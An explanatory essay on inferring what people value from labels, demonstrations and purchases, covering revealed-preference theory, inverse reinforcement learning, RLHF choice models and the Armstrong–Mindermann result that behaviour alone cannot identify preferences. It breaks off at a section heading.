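# Learning from expert labels, demonstrations and purchases: do human decisions reveal what is valuable?

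## What does it mean to learn what is valuable from human decisions?

Many AI systems get their goals from decision data, which are records of what people chose, labelled, did or bought. Engineers train a system to act as if these decisions showed what is worth aiming for, instead of defining in rules or numbers what makes an answer helpful, a drive safe or a film worth watching. This treats each decision as a measurement of value. But people make decisions while tired, misinformed, tempted or anxious to please, so the measurement can be wrong, and often nobody knows by how much.

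Most decision data are labels, demonstrations, or records of purchases and clicks. Labels are judgments that a person, called an annotator, makes about examples so that a system can learn from them, such as marking the better of two answers to a question about boiling eggs. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of a person's actions on a task, such as a commuter's steering, braking and signalling on the way to work. Purchases and clicks are by-products of ordinary life, as when a shopper chooses one brand of coffee over another or a viewer opens one of a dozen videos on the screen. An annotator knows that the decision will be used to train a system, but a shopper rarely thinks about this.

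*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds pushing a robot away and switching it off to the list of behaviour that a system can learn from. It proposes treating all such behaviour as a choice, often an implicit one, in favour of what is better by the person's own standards. The proposal is useful because it makes clear that, to interpret a push as a choice, the designer must decide what else the person could have done.

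### Why designers rely on decisions

The greatest attraction of learning from human decisions is probably that nobody has to write down a theory of what is valuable. A learning system needs a reward function, the numerical objective it is trained to maximise, and for most everyday tasks this is very hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, uses driving as its example. A hand-written reward would have to list every behaviour that matters (stopping at red lights, staying off the pavement, avoiding pedestrians) and give each a weight, so someone would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Drivers make that trade-off every day, and their recorded driving reflects it even though they couldn't state it. Other tasks are hard to specify but easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write out the joint movements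 a simulated figure needs to run properly, although anyone can see whether it is doing so.

Decisions are also plentiful. Websites routinely log clicks, and *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) notes that surveying people about what they want costs more than tracking what they click. Labels and demonstrations are more expensive, since someone has to pay the annotators or record the experts, but a small amount can be enough. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that one influential method requires human feedback on as little as 1% of the system's actions.

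Another argument is that decisions are harder to fake than statements. Anyone can tell a pollster that they care about fresh vegetables, but buying them takes money that could have been spent on something else. This argument works well for purchases and for skilled demonstrations, which take effort and ability. It is much weaker for labels from annotators who are paid the same whether or not they are careful, and it hardly applies to clicks, which take a fraction of a second. Unfortunately, low-effort data like these tend to be the cheapest to collect.

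### From a person's good to a trained system

Several steps lie between what is good for a person and the behaviour of a system trained on that person's decisions. Suppose a man with a sore knee asks a chatbot what to do and gets two answers to compare. Gentle exercise would help him most, and only the second answer recommends it, so the second answer has the higher utility for him. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, either for a person or by that person's own standards. People dispute which of these it should measure, and the choice matters here because what would help the man's knee may differ from what he would endorse.

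His decision depends on what he believes and wants. He may favour the first answer because he wrongly thinks that a sore joint needs rest, or he may know better and still want permission to stay on the sofa. His decision can also depart from his beliefs and wants. If it is late and the second answer is long, he may pick the first because it is the one he has read.

The record shows that the person chose the first answer, but usually not why, how confident he was, how long he looked, or what time of day it was. Even in medicine, where the stakes are higher, Kleinberg et al. know of no algorithm for automating doctors' judgments that accounts for fatigue. They say that developers typically do not collect the one figure they would need, the number of hours the doctor had already worked.

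Next, training turns many such records into a learned reward by picking out some feature of the winning answers that explains why they won. Brevity, friendliness and advice to rest would all fit the man's choice. If engineers pool records from thousands of people, the learned reward may also describe a compromise that none of them holds. Finally, engineers train a system to score well on this reward. The system may produce answers unlike any that people compared, and on those answers the learned reward is an extrapolation. A small error in the reward can matter a great deal at this step, because training favors whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only by mistake.

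The remedies differ from step to step. More comparisons would help to distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for advice to rest, and better logging would make the record more complete. Neither would correct the man's false belief about knees, which would affect every further comparison he made.

### The economists' version

The idea that choices show what people value came to AI from economics. Nineteenth-century economists explained demand by pleasure, which nobody could observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces how the theory of consumer choice moved in stages towards things that economists could observe. In the 1930s and 1940s, the theory dropped amounts of pleasure and kept only rankings of better and worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to "start anew … dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia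 of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Economists would define preference by choice, without referring to mental states. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone based on their choices. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked.

Scholars disagree about how radical Samuelson meant to be. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) concluded from Samuelson's early work that he favoured a theory that included utility from about mid-1938, though only as a ranking, and that his reputation for wanting to abolish utility when he was young is misleading. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his aim was more practical: he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. Most economists never adopted the radical version anyway, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

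If a preference is just a pattern of choices, then no choice can misrepresent it, and an AI system that predicts a person's choices perfectly has learned everything there is to learn about their preferences. The worry that tired annotators and tempted shoppers make choices that misrepresent their preferences makes sense only if preferences are something beyond the choices themselves. Philosophers still disagree about whether they are.

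Samuelson's approach did provide a test of whether choices are consistent. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) set out its modern form in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first over the second. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never also reveal the opposite preference. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and she spends £10 on two apples and four loaves when four apples and two loaves would have cost £8. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £10 on four apples and two loaves when last week's basket would have cost £8. Her first purchase reveals a preference for the basket with more loaves and her second reveals the opposite, so together they violate the axiom.

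In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test from pairs to chains, so that a shopper may not reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved the central result in 1967. Given any finite list of prices and purchases, a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when some utility function fits the whole list, meaning that every basket bought has at least as much utility as any other basket the shopper could have afforded with the same money. (The theorem excludes trivial functions, such as one that gives every basket the same utility.) One equivalent form of the condition asks for a utility level U and a positive number λ for each week, such that for every pair of weeks s and t:

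U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at week t's prices)

Here λ(t) is the worth of an extra pound in week t. The inequality means that another week's basket can exceed the utility of the one she bought by at most what its extra cost was worth to her. For the shopper above, the first week requires the apple-heavy basket to have at least 2λ(1) less utility than the bread-heavy one, and the second week requires the bread-heavy basket to have at least 2λ(2) less utility than the apple-heavy one. No numbers can satisfy both requirements. When suitable numbers exist, a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities.

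The theorem is a real achievement, but it shows only that a utility function exists, not that it is unique. Any rescaling that keeps the order of the baskets fits the purchases equally well. The theorem also doesn't show that the function measures welfare. A man who buys the same cigarettes every week, whatever they cost that week, can pass the test, and the resulting function will rank cigarettes highly but contain no information about the harm to his health. People also choose for reasons other than their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists concern for others, views about justice and commitments to tradition, and concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

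Failing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are inconsistent, either. In an example from the same entry, a dinner guest named Erna politely refuses the last apple in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Her choices are sensible, but they look inconsistent because the record treats "an apple" and "the last apple" as the same option. Demuynck and Hjertstrand also note that household spending frequently fails the tests for a single consumer, and that economists now often model households as several people who bargain. A streaming account that a family shares would pose much the same problem.

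Afriat's test also requires knowing prices and budgets, which determine what else the shopper could have bought. A log of clicks seldom records the alternatives, which might include something the viewer would have preferred to the video they opened, such as a walk.

### Imitation, inferred rewards and reward models

The simplest way to use decision data is imitation, in which a system predicts what a person would do in each situation and then does it. For example, a system trained on thousands of X-rays labelled with radiologists' diagnoses will produce the diagnosis that a radiologist would probably have given. Imitation in this form doesn't require an account of why people decided as they did, but it also offers no obvious way to tell a habit worth copying from a mistake.

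Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reason behind observed behaviour, expressed as a reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function and the system works out how to behave. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued, in a line quoted by The Gradient, that a reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A driver's habits on one road may be useless on another, but a system that knew what the driver cared about could work out how to drive on both.

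Ng and Russell began by assuming that the expert behaves optimally. A reward function then fits the expert's behaviour if, in every situation, the expert's action leads to at least as much reward in the long run as any other action would. For a world with finitely many states the condition is short:

(P* − P) (I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every alternative action

R lists the reward for each state. P* is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's action, and P is the same table for an alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The middle term turns immediate rewards into long-run values under the expert's behaviour, and the first term compares where the two actions lead.

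Setting every reward to zero satisfies the condition whatever the expert does, because every action is then equally good. Many less trivial reward functions satisfy it too. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of the problem. As heuristics for choosing among the candidates, they suggested preferring reward functions under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and those with small, sparse rewards. These heuristics are reasonable ways to get a usable answer, but they are not evidence about the expert, who may well care about many things, some only slightly.

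A designer who only wants a system to perform well sometimes doesn't need to recover the expert's reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A system's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what the expert values.

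Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces demonstrations with judgments. Annotators do not have to perform the task, only to compare attempts at it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. The aim was behaviour that people would prefer, for as few questions as possible. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the procedure as a loop of four phases:

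1. The system acts, at first at random, and stores clips of what it did.
2. An annotator looks at pairs of clips and marks one as better, or the two as equal.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to these judgments. A reward model is a trained model that predicts human judgments and supplies the reward for further training.
4. The system trains to score well on the reward model, and the loop starts again with new clips.

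For chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this method still assumes a reward function describes people's preferences well. They find a similar assumption in work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show a user. In many papers in that field, researchers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

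### The formula that links value to choice

Whichever method they use, designers who infer a reward from decisions need a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's utilities to their decisions. Assuming that people always pick the best option will not do, because a single slip would then contradict the model. The usual rule lets people make random errors, and makes bad errors rarer than small ones. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from physics. If U(c) is the utility a person can expect from option c, the probability of choosing c is

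P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options)

The sensitivity parameter β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. In comparisons between clips, a clip's utility is the sum of the rewards for everything that happens in it.

With only two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards:

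P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their rewards: log(P(A over B) ÷ P(B over A)) = r(A) − r(B). Fitting a reward model means adjusting its rewards to make the annotators' judgments as probable as possible.

Suppose someone picks A over B 73 times in 100. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. These log odds equal β times the reward gap between A and B, so the inferred gap is about 1 if β is 1 and about 0.5 if β is 2. The 100 choices fit both readings equally well. The person could care a good deal about the difference and choose rather carelessly, or care half as much and choose with more care.

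This matters mainly when designers combine data from different people, since for a single person and a single pair, A comes out ahead either way. If the true gap is 1 for two annotators, a careless one with β = 1 picks A 73 times in 100, and a careful one with β = 2 picks it 88 times. A designer who assumes the same β for both will conclude that the careful annotator values A's advantage twice as much.

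More data reduces the uncertainty due to chance. With 100 choices and β = 1, the gap could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. With 10,000 choices, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.04 either way. But the calculation assumes that errors are random and that β is right, and no number of choices between A and B can test either assumption.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review several justifications for Boltzmann rationality besides convenience. One is that it is the least committal distribution (technically, the one with maximum entropy) that matches certain facts about observed behaviour. Another is that it describes an agent for whom finding the best option takes effort. Marketing researchers often use an alternative, random-utility models, in which a person always chooses the best option but the utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is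 that random noise cannot represent people's systematic errors, such as overweighting losses or being swayed by the wording of a question.

### Inversion problems

Kleinberg et al. call the general problem of inferring an unobserved mental state from behaviour an inversion problem, and they compare it to sonar. A submarine commander wants a picture of the surrounding sea but has only the delays before each pulse of sound comes back. To turn those delays into distances, the commander needs to know the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If sound travels at 1,500 metres a second, an echo after two seconds means an object is 1,500 metres away. If the commander uses the wrong speed, every distance is wrong by the same proportion, however many pulses the submarine sends. The β in the previous formulas plays much the same role as the speed of sound.

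On their account, behaviour is only indirect evidence of what is valuable, and the danger is that it looks like a direct record. A program that predicts which posts a user will open seems to have learned what the user likes, and one that predicts a radiologist's diagnosis seems to have learned radiology. Developers usually test such programs against more clicks or more diagnoses. These tests don't reveal whether a program has learned what is valuable or only how to predict decisions, because a program that reproduces people's errors scores well on a test that contains the same errors. Their imaginary smart pantry, which restocks whatever its owner eats, would pass such a test while making the owner's diet worse.

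Whether a task is an inversion problem depends on its goal. A company that wants only to maximise clicks has a pure prediction problem, and more data will help. Kleinberg et al. think such cases are rare, and say they struggled to find examples in which behaviour transparently shows the mental state of interest. This is an impression rather than a count, and they were looking for gaps between behaviour and mental states. They also accept that quick, automatic choices are often good, and sometimes better than deliberate ones, when the surroundings are predictable and people have had practice. By "preferences" they mean something close to what a person would choose after attending to the relevant facts and reflecting. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

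Partial inversion is possible, as search engines show. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a better one is lower down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, and search companies could then discount clicks on high-ranking results. In the earlier example, suppose that A always came first on the screen when it won 73 times in 100, and that coming first adds 0.5 to the log odds. The real gap in reward is then 0.5, not 1. Swapping the order makes it possible to recover this gap. With B first, the gap and the advantage of position cancel out, so A wins only 50 times in 100 and the log odds are 0. Averaging the log odds from the two orders, 1 and 0, gives 0.5.

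The correction works because an experimenter can move A and B around the screen while the person's opinion of them stays the same. Sonar engineers can similarly calculate the speed of sound by sending a pulse to an object at a known distance. No one can do this for the whole path from wants to choices, because we don't know anyone's wants in advance. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own wishes.

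## Can behaviour alone show what a person wants?

It is hard to name an observation that would refute the idea that people act to frustrate their own wishes. Someone who hated crisps and was perfectly bad at getting what she wanted would buy them every day, just as someone who loved them might. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagined a system that knows how the world works and exactly what a person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer. Even that system cannot work out what the person wants without an assumption about how the person's wants lead to actions.

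### Planners and rewards

In this framework, two unknowns lie behind a person's behaviour. One is a reward function, R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The other is a planner, p, the rule that turns what the person wants into what the person does. The planner includes all the person's skill, along with their forgetfulness, impatience and bad habits. Applying a planner to a reward function yields a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

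p(R) = π

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with someone's behaviour if together they yield that person's policy π. The system is given π and has to find both p and R, which is a bit like finding two numbers from their product.

The theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy under some planner. The proof takes an arbitrary policy π and an arbitrary reward function R, and considers the planner that yields π whatever reward function it receives. This planner yields π when given R, so R is compatible with π. Since R could have been anything, observing π rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this proof trivial. Behaviour also does little to narrow down the planner, because any planner that yields π for some reward function remains a candidate.

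Suppose an office canteen offers crisps or fruit every afternoon, and Dana always takes the crisps. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for crisps | Reward for fruit | How Dana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves crisps and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the higher reward |
| She hates crisps and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lower reward |
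| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes crisps out of habit, whatever the rewards |

Three explanations of Dana's choices predict that she will take crisps from the canteen tomorrow: she loves them and chooses what she wants, she hates them but always chooses the opposite of what she wants, or she doesn't care and chooses from habit. An assistant ordering for her should get crisps in the first case, fruit in the second, and whatever is cheapest in the third. More observation doesn't show which explanation is right. If the canteen doubles the price of crisps and Dana still buys them, she may love them that much, but she would also buy them under the other two explanations. Asking her doesn't help either, because what she says is also behaviour, and if she always acts against her wants, she would say she loves crisps when she wants fruit.

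The true explanation may well be that Dana would rather eat fruit but gives in when she is hungry. That predicts crisps as well.

Designers usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner in advance, most often Boltzmann rationality. This produces an answer, but a good fit is no evidence that they chose the right planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under this rule any behaviour can be fitted by a trivial reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If Dana takes crisps 90 times in 100, crisps score log 0.9 and fruit scores log 0.1, and with β = 1 the formula gives exactly 90% for crisps.

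### What ignorance could cost

How badly could a system do by acting on the wrong reward function? The usual measure is regret, the gap between the most reward a system could have earned for the person and the reward it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function for which

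regret ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function)

Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so the system can't rule that one out.

In the canteen, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant orders something worth −1 to Dana instead of something worth 1. An assistant that always orders crisps risks a regret of 2, since Dana may hate them. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, whatever Dana wants, and no other way of ordering guarantees less. Tossing a coin requires no knowledge of Dana's behaviour, so without assumptions about her planner, even perfect knowledge of her behaviour can't lower the worst-case expected regret. The worst case may be very unlikely, but estimating how unlikely requires assumptions about which planners people have.

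### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face this kind of difficulty. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists pick a simple one. Perhaps a system could likewise prefer the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.

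Take any compatible pair, including the sensible one that a close friend of Dana's might give. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, and it will output Dana's policy. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program that outputs the policy, in turn, needs only a few more instructions to output any of these:

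- **Habit.** The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and follows the policy.
- **Perfect success.** The reward is 1 for whatever Dana would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Perfect failure.** The reward is −1 for whatever Dana would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

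Putting the two steps together gives, for each of these pairs,

complexity of the pair ≤ complexity of any compatible pair + a small constant

These are the canteen explanations extended to Dana's whole life. If we assume she always succeeds in getting what she wants, then she never makes a mistake, and when she misses a train, she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. A preference for simplicity can penalise them by at most the small constant.

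Reversing a pair is cheaper still. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed pair fits exactly as well, at the price of two minus signs. Dana's friend might give a subtle and correct account, in which she wants to be healthy, underestimates how hungry she will be at four o'clock and regrets the crisps by five. An account in which she wants to be ill, and her planner is upside down to match, takes almost the same amount of code.

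This part of the argument is less solid than the theorem. Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. In that language, the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly, and they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. With that restriction, they prove the results about degenerate and reversed pairs. An appendix extends the results on degenerate pairs to measures that also count a program's running time, but only sketches the proof. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought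 it suggestive, but not clearly applicable to the techniques machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models.

A larger gap is that "about as simple" does not mean "simpler", and a strict preference for simplicity picks the shortest program even if it is only one symbol shorter. The shortest program that generates Dana's behaviour might use her real wants and her real planner. A programmer would then have to build the degenerate pairs on top of that program, which would make them slightly longer. To close this gap, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, but they only conjecture this.

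"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases is more complex than a description of their behaviour alone. The paper's evidence for this is mixed. A sensible account has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to include how much stronger. This shows that the sensible account is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too. A better argument is that people disagree about what is rational even when they are looking at the same behaviour. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, people gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some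 changed their minds after hearing an argument. A more basic reason to accept the conjecture is that evolution did not build brains with one part for wants and another for planning, so the shortest description of what a brain does is unlikely to have those two parts. The conjecture is probably true, but nobody has proved it.

### Why more data does not settle it either

Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) made clear that the ambiguities they had in mind are much milder. Some are harmless because they are only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes which action is best.

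Other ambiguities come from watching a person in too few environments. If the crisps are always next to the till, Dana may want crisps or she may want whatever is quickest to reach, and moving the crisps to the far end of the counter will show which. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can remove all ambiguity of this kind with a small number of experiments. But their proof assumes that the person behaves optimally in each one. Without that assumption, moving the crisps only shows what Dana does in one more situation, and an anti-rational planner or a habit will explain that choice as easily as the earlier ones.

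Assuming that a person plans in the same way in every environment is not enough to show what they want from their behaviour. Someone who always maximises a reward function behaves, in every environment, just like someone who always minimises its negative (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*).

The problem doesn't depend on perverse planners, either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who tries several options again and again, learning which of them pay off, but who sometimes mistakes a failure for a success. If an option works 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, it will seem to work 70% of the time. A clear-sighted user, in a world where every option really worked as often as it seems to, would make the same choices with the same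 probabilities for ever. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is watching. (*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for annotators' comparisons.)

### Telling mistakes from wants

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of Bob, who has smoked for years and would carry on even if a treatment let anyone quit. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would only start again. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts what he will do across a wide range of situations, including many that have never arisen. Yet most people would not want Bob's AI assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They would say he smokes because he is addicted, based on what they know about addiction rather than a closer study of his purchases. Someone else might insist that Bob does value smoking and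 only wishes he didn't. More evidence about Bob's behaviour would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept the same complete record of it.

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only had to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thought even this problem was wide open.

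Christiano argues that if engineers want a system to do a task as well as a person, a more accurate model of the person is always better, and a perfect model gives perfect imitation. If they want it to do better than the person, it has to separate the behaviour worth keeping from the mistakes. Modelling behaviour more accurately doesn't make that distinction, as Kleinberg et al. also point out. It requires a model of the person's errors, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepted that cognitive science might one day supply such a model, but thought it much more likely to show that the question was badly defined. The best single answer to what the human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, and few people want an assistant to maximise that for them.

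### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly infer one another's goals, often correctly. Anyone who sees a stranger pulling a door marked "push" knows the stranger wants to go through it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note that people can infer goals even from failed actions, and they built a system to do the same. It assumes that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. A person who walks into a dead end may therefore have gone there because they didn't look far enough ahead, not because they wanted to be there.

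Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people infer what others want from their behaviour. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must be relying on assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as acting more or less rationally. One example is that people generally don't want to be in pain. People often agree in their judgements of others, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions, and engineers might be able to write some of them down. But in a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour, so a system built on one society's assumptions may misread people from another.

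In the discussion below Armstrong's informal version, he and a commenter disagreed about how many assumptions a system would need. The commenter described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich, when the alternative was a stab in the gut, and thought this was enough to rule out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong replied that any particular reading is easy to exclude, but a vast number of others remain, many simpler than the sensible one. Excluding them all by example would amount to specifying a person's values by hand. The commenter reasonably answered that a few more tests might make harmful readings rare without singling out the right one. Neither could show how many harmful readings would be left.

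Another way to learn what a person wants is to look at how they reach a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against a man who has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. Inspecting Alice's reasoning would show whether she relied on the cards or on his manner. But the inspector would have to know what each part of her reasoning represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a computer program whose variables have descriptive names.

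### What uncertain decisions reveal

With modest assumptions, behaviour can reveal a lot about what a person wants. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study yes-or-no decisions whose correct answer the person may not know. Their main example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be how bad the doctor thinks it is to treat a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c how bad it is to leave a real one untreated. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × c from treating and q × (1 − c) from not treating. Treating is therefore better whenever q is greater than c.

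Obvious cases reveal nothing about c, the probability of a heart attack above which a doctor treats. Whether c is 0.1 or 0.9, a doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and doesn't treat one who certainly isn't. Uncertain cases are more informative. A doctor who treats at a probability of 20% but not at 10% has a c between 0.1 and 0.2, and so considers a missed heart attack between four and nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

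Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

m ≥ log(2/δ) ÷ (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the doctor's threshold are. If all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common among the patients, p is 1, and 74 decisions will locate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If close cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740. If every case is obvious, no number of decisions is enough.

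An observer can find c as precisely as they like even if the doctor is not perfectly rational. She may, for example, look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the other tests, as long as the observer knows this. An observer who doesn't know which tests she ignores can still find c under further technical conditions, but needs to see more decisions. If the observer assumes only that she is close to optimal, they can't determine c exactly, even with unlimited data.

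None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to die but fails to bring that about. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost, and they concede that neither assumption is safe in practice. Still, it is very plausible that a doctor wants to be right, and it is encouraging that so much follows from that assumption.

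Experiments can help too, but they also rely on assumptions. Biechy and colleagues consider a user with confirmation bias, who discounts the failures of an option they already believe in. An observer can expose this bias by making a favoured option fail many times in a row, since an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will carry on. The test works because the observer only has to distinguish between two precisely described kinds of user. It can fail when the user's misperceptions don't depend on what they already believe. It also involves deliberately making people's choices fail, which few of them would welcome.

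### How much the theorem threatens practice

For many narrow uses, the theorem poses little problem. Engineers who infer rewards already assume something about the planner, and in a narrow domain the assumption can be quite good. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published real-world application of IRL used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. In that setting, it is safe to assume that drivers generally want to reach their destinations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm showed that a system can also perform well without recovering the person's reward function, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes much the same point about RLHF.

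The theorem does rule out learning a person's values and biases together from behaviour, with no assumptions about either. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how trying to do so can fail. They simulated agents with various biases, moving around small grids in search of rewards, and trained a neural network to infer both how the agents planned and what they wanted. In one version, they first taught the network to plan like an optimal agent and then let it adjust to the simulated agents. Planning optimally for the rewards it inferred earned, on average, 86% of the maximum. When they skipped the first step, this fell to about 3%. Yet the version without that step was better at predicting what an optimal agent would do after the walls of the grid had moved, with 72% accuracy against 64%, so an engineer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the version that inferred the rewards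 far less well.

Researchers now estimate preferences and errors together, but they start from assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models rather than people, assumes a utility function with a few adjustable parameters, a planning procedure and prior probabilities for all the unknowns. The accuracy of the estimates depends on these choices.

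The threat grows with the scope of the system. Christiano thought that a simple model of human error could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. People also make systematic mistakes about health and money, and they disagree about which choices are mistakes. A system with the wrong account of Bob's smoking could still predict his purchases perfectly. Designers in these areas should state their normative assumptions openly so that others can dispute them. The theorem does not show how much harm an assumption does when it is only slightly wrong, as most real assumptions are.

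## How wrong are the inferred values when the model of the chooser is wrong?

Every choice model is at least slightly wrong, because nobody's behaviour follows a formula exactly. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, designers can start with a crude model of people and improve it over time. But if small errors can cause large ones, even an excellent model could mislead. Researchers have proved theorems that support each view, and the theorems differ mainly in what they assume the designer already knows.

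### Which mistakes do no harm

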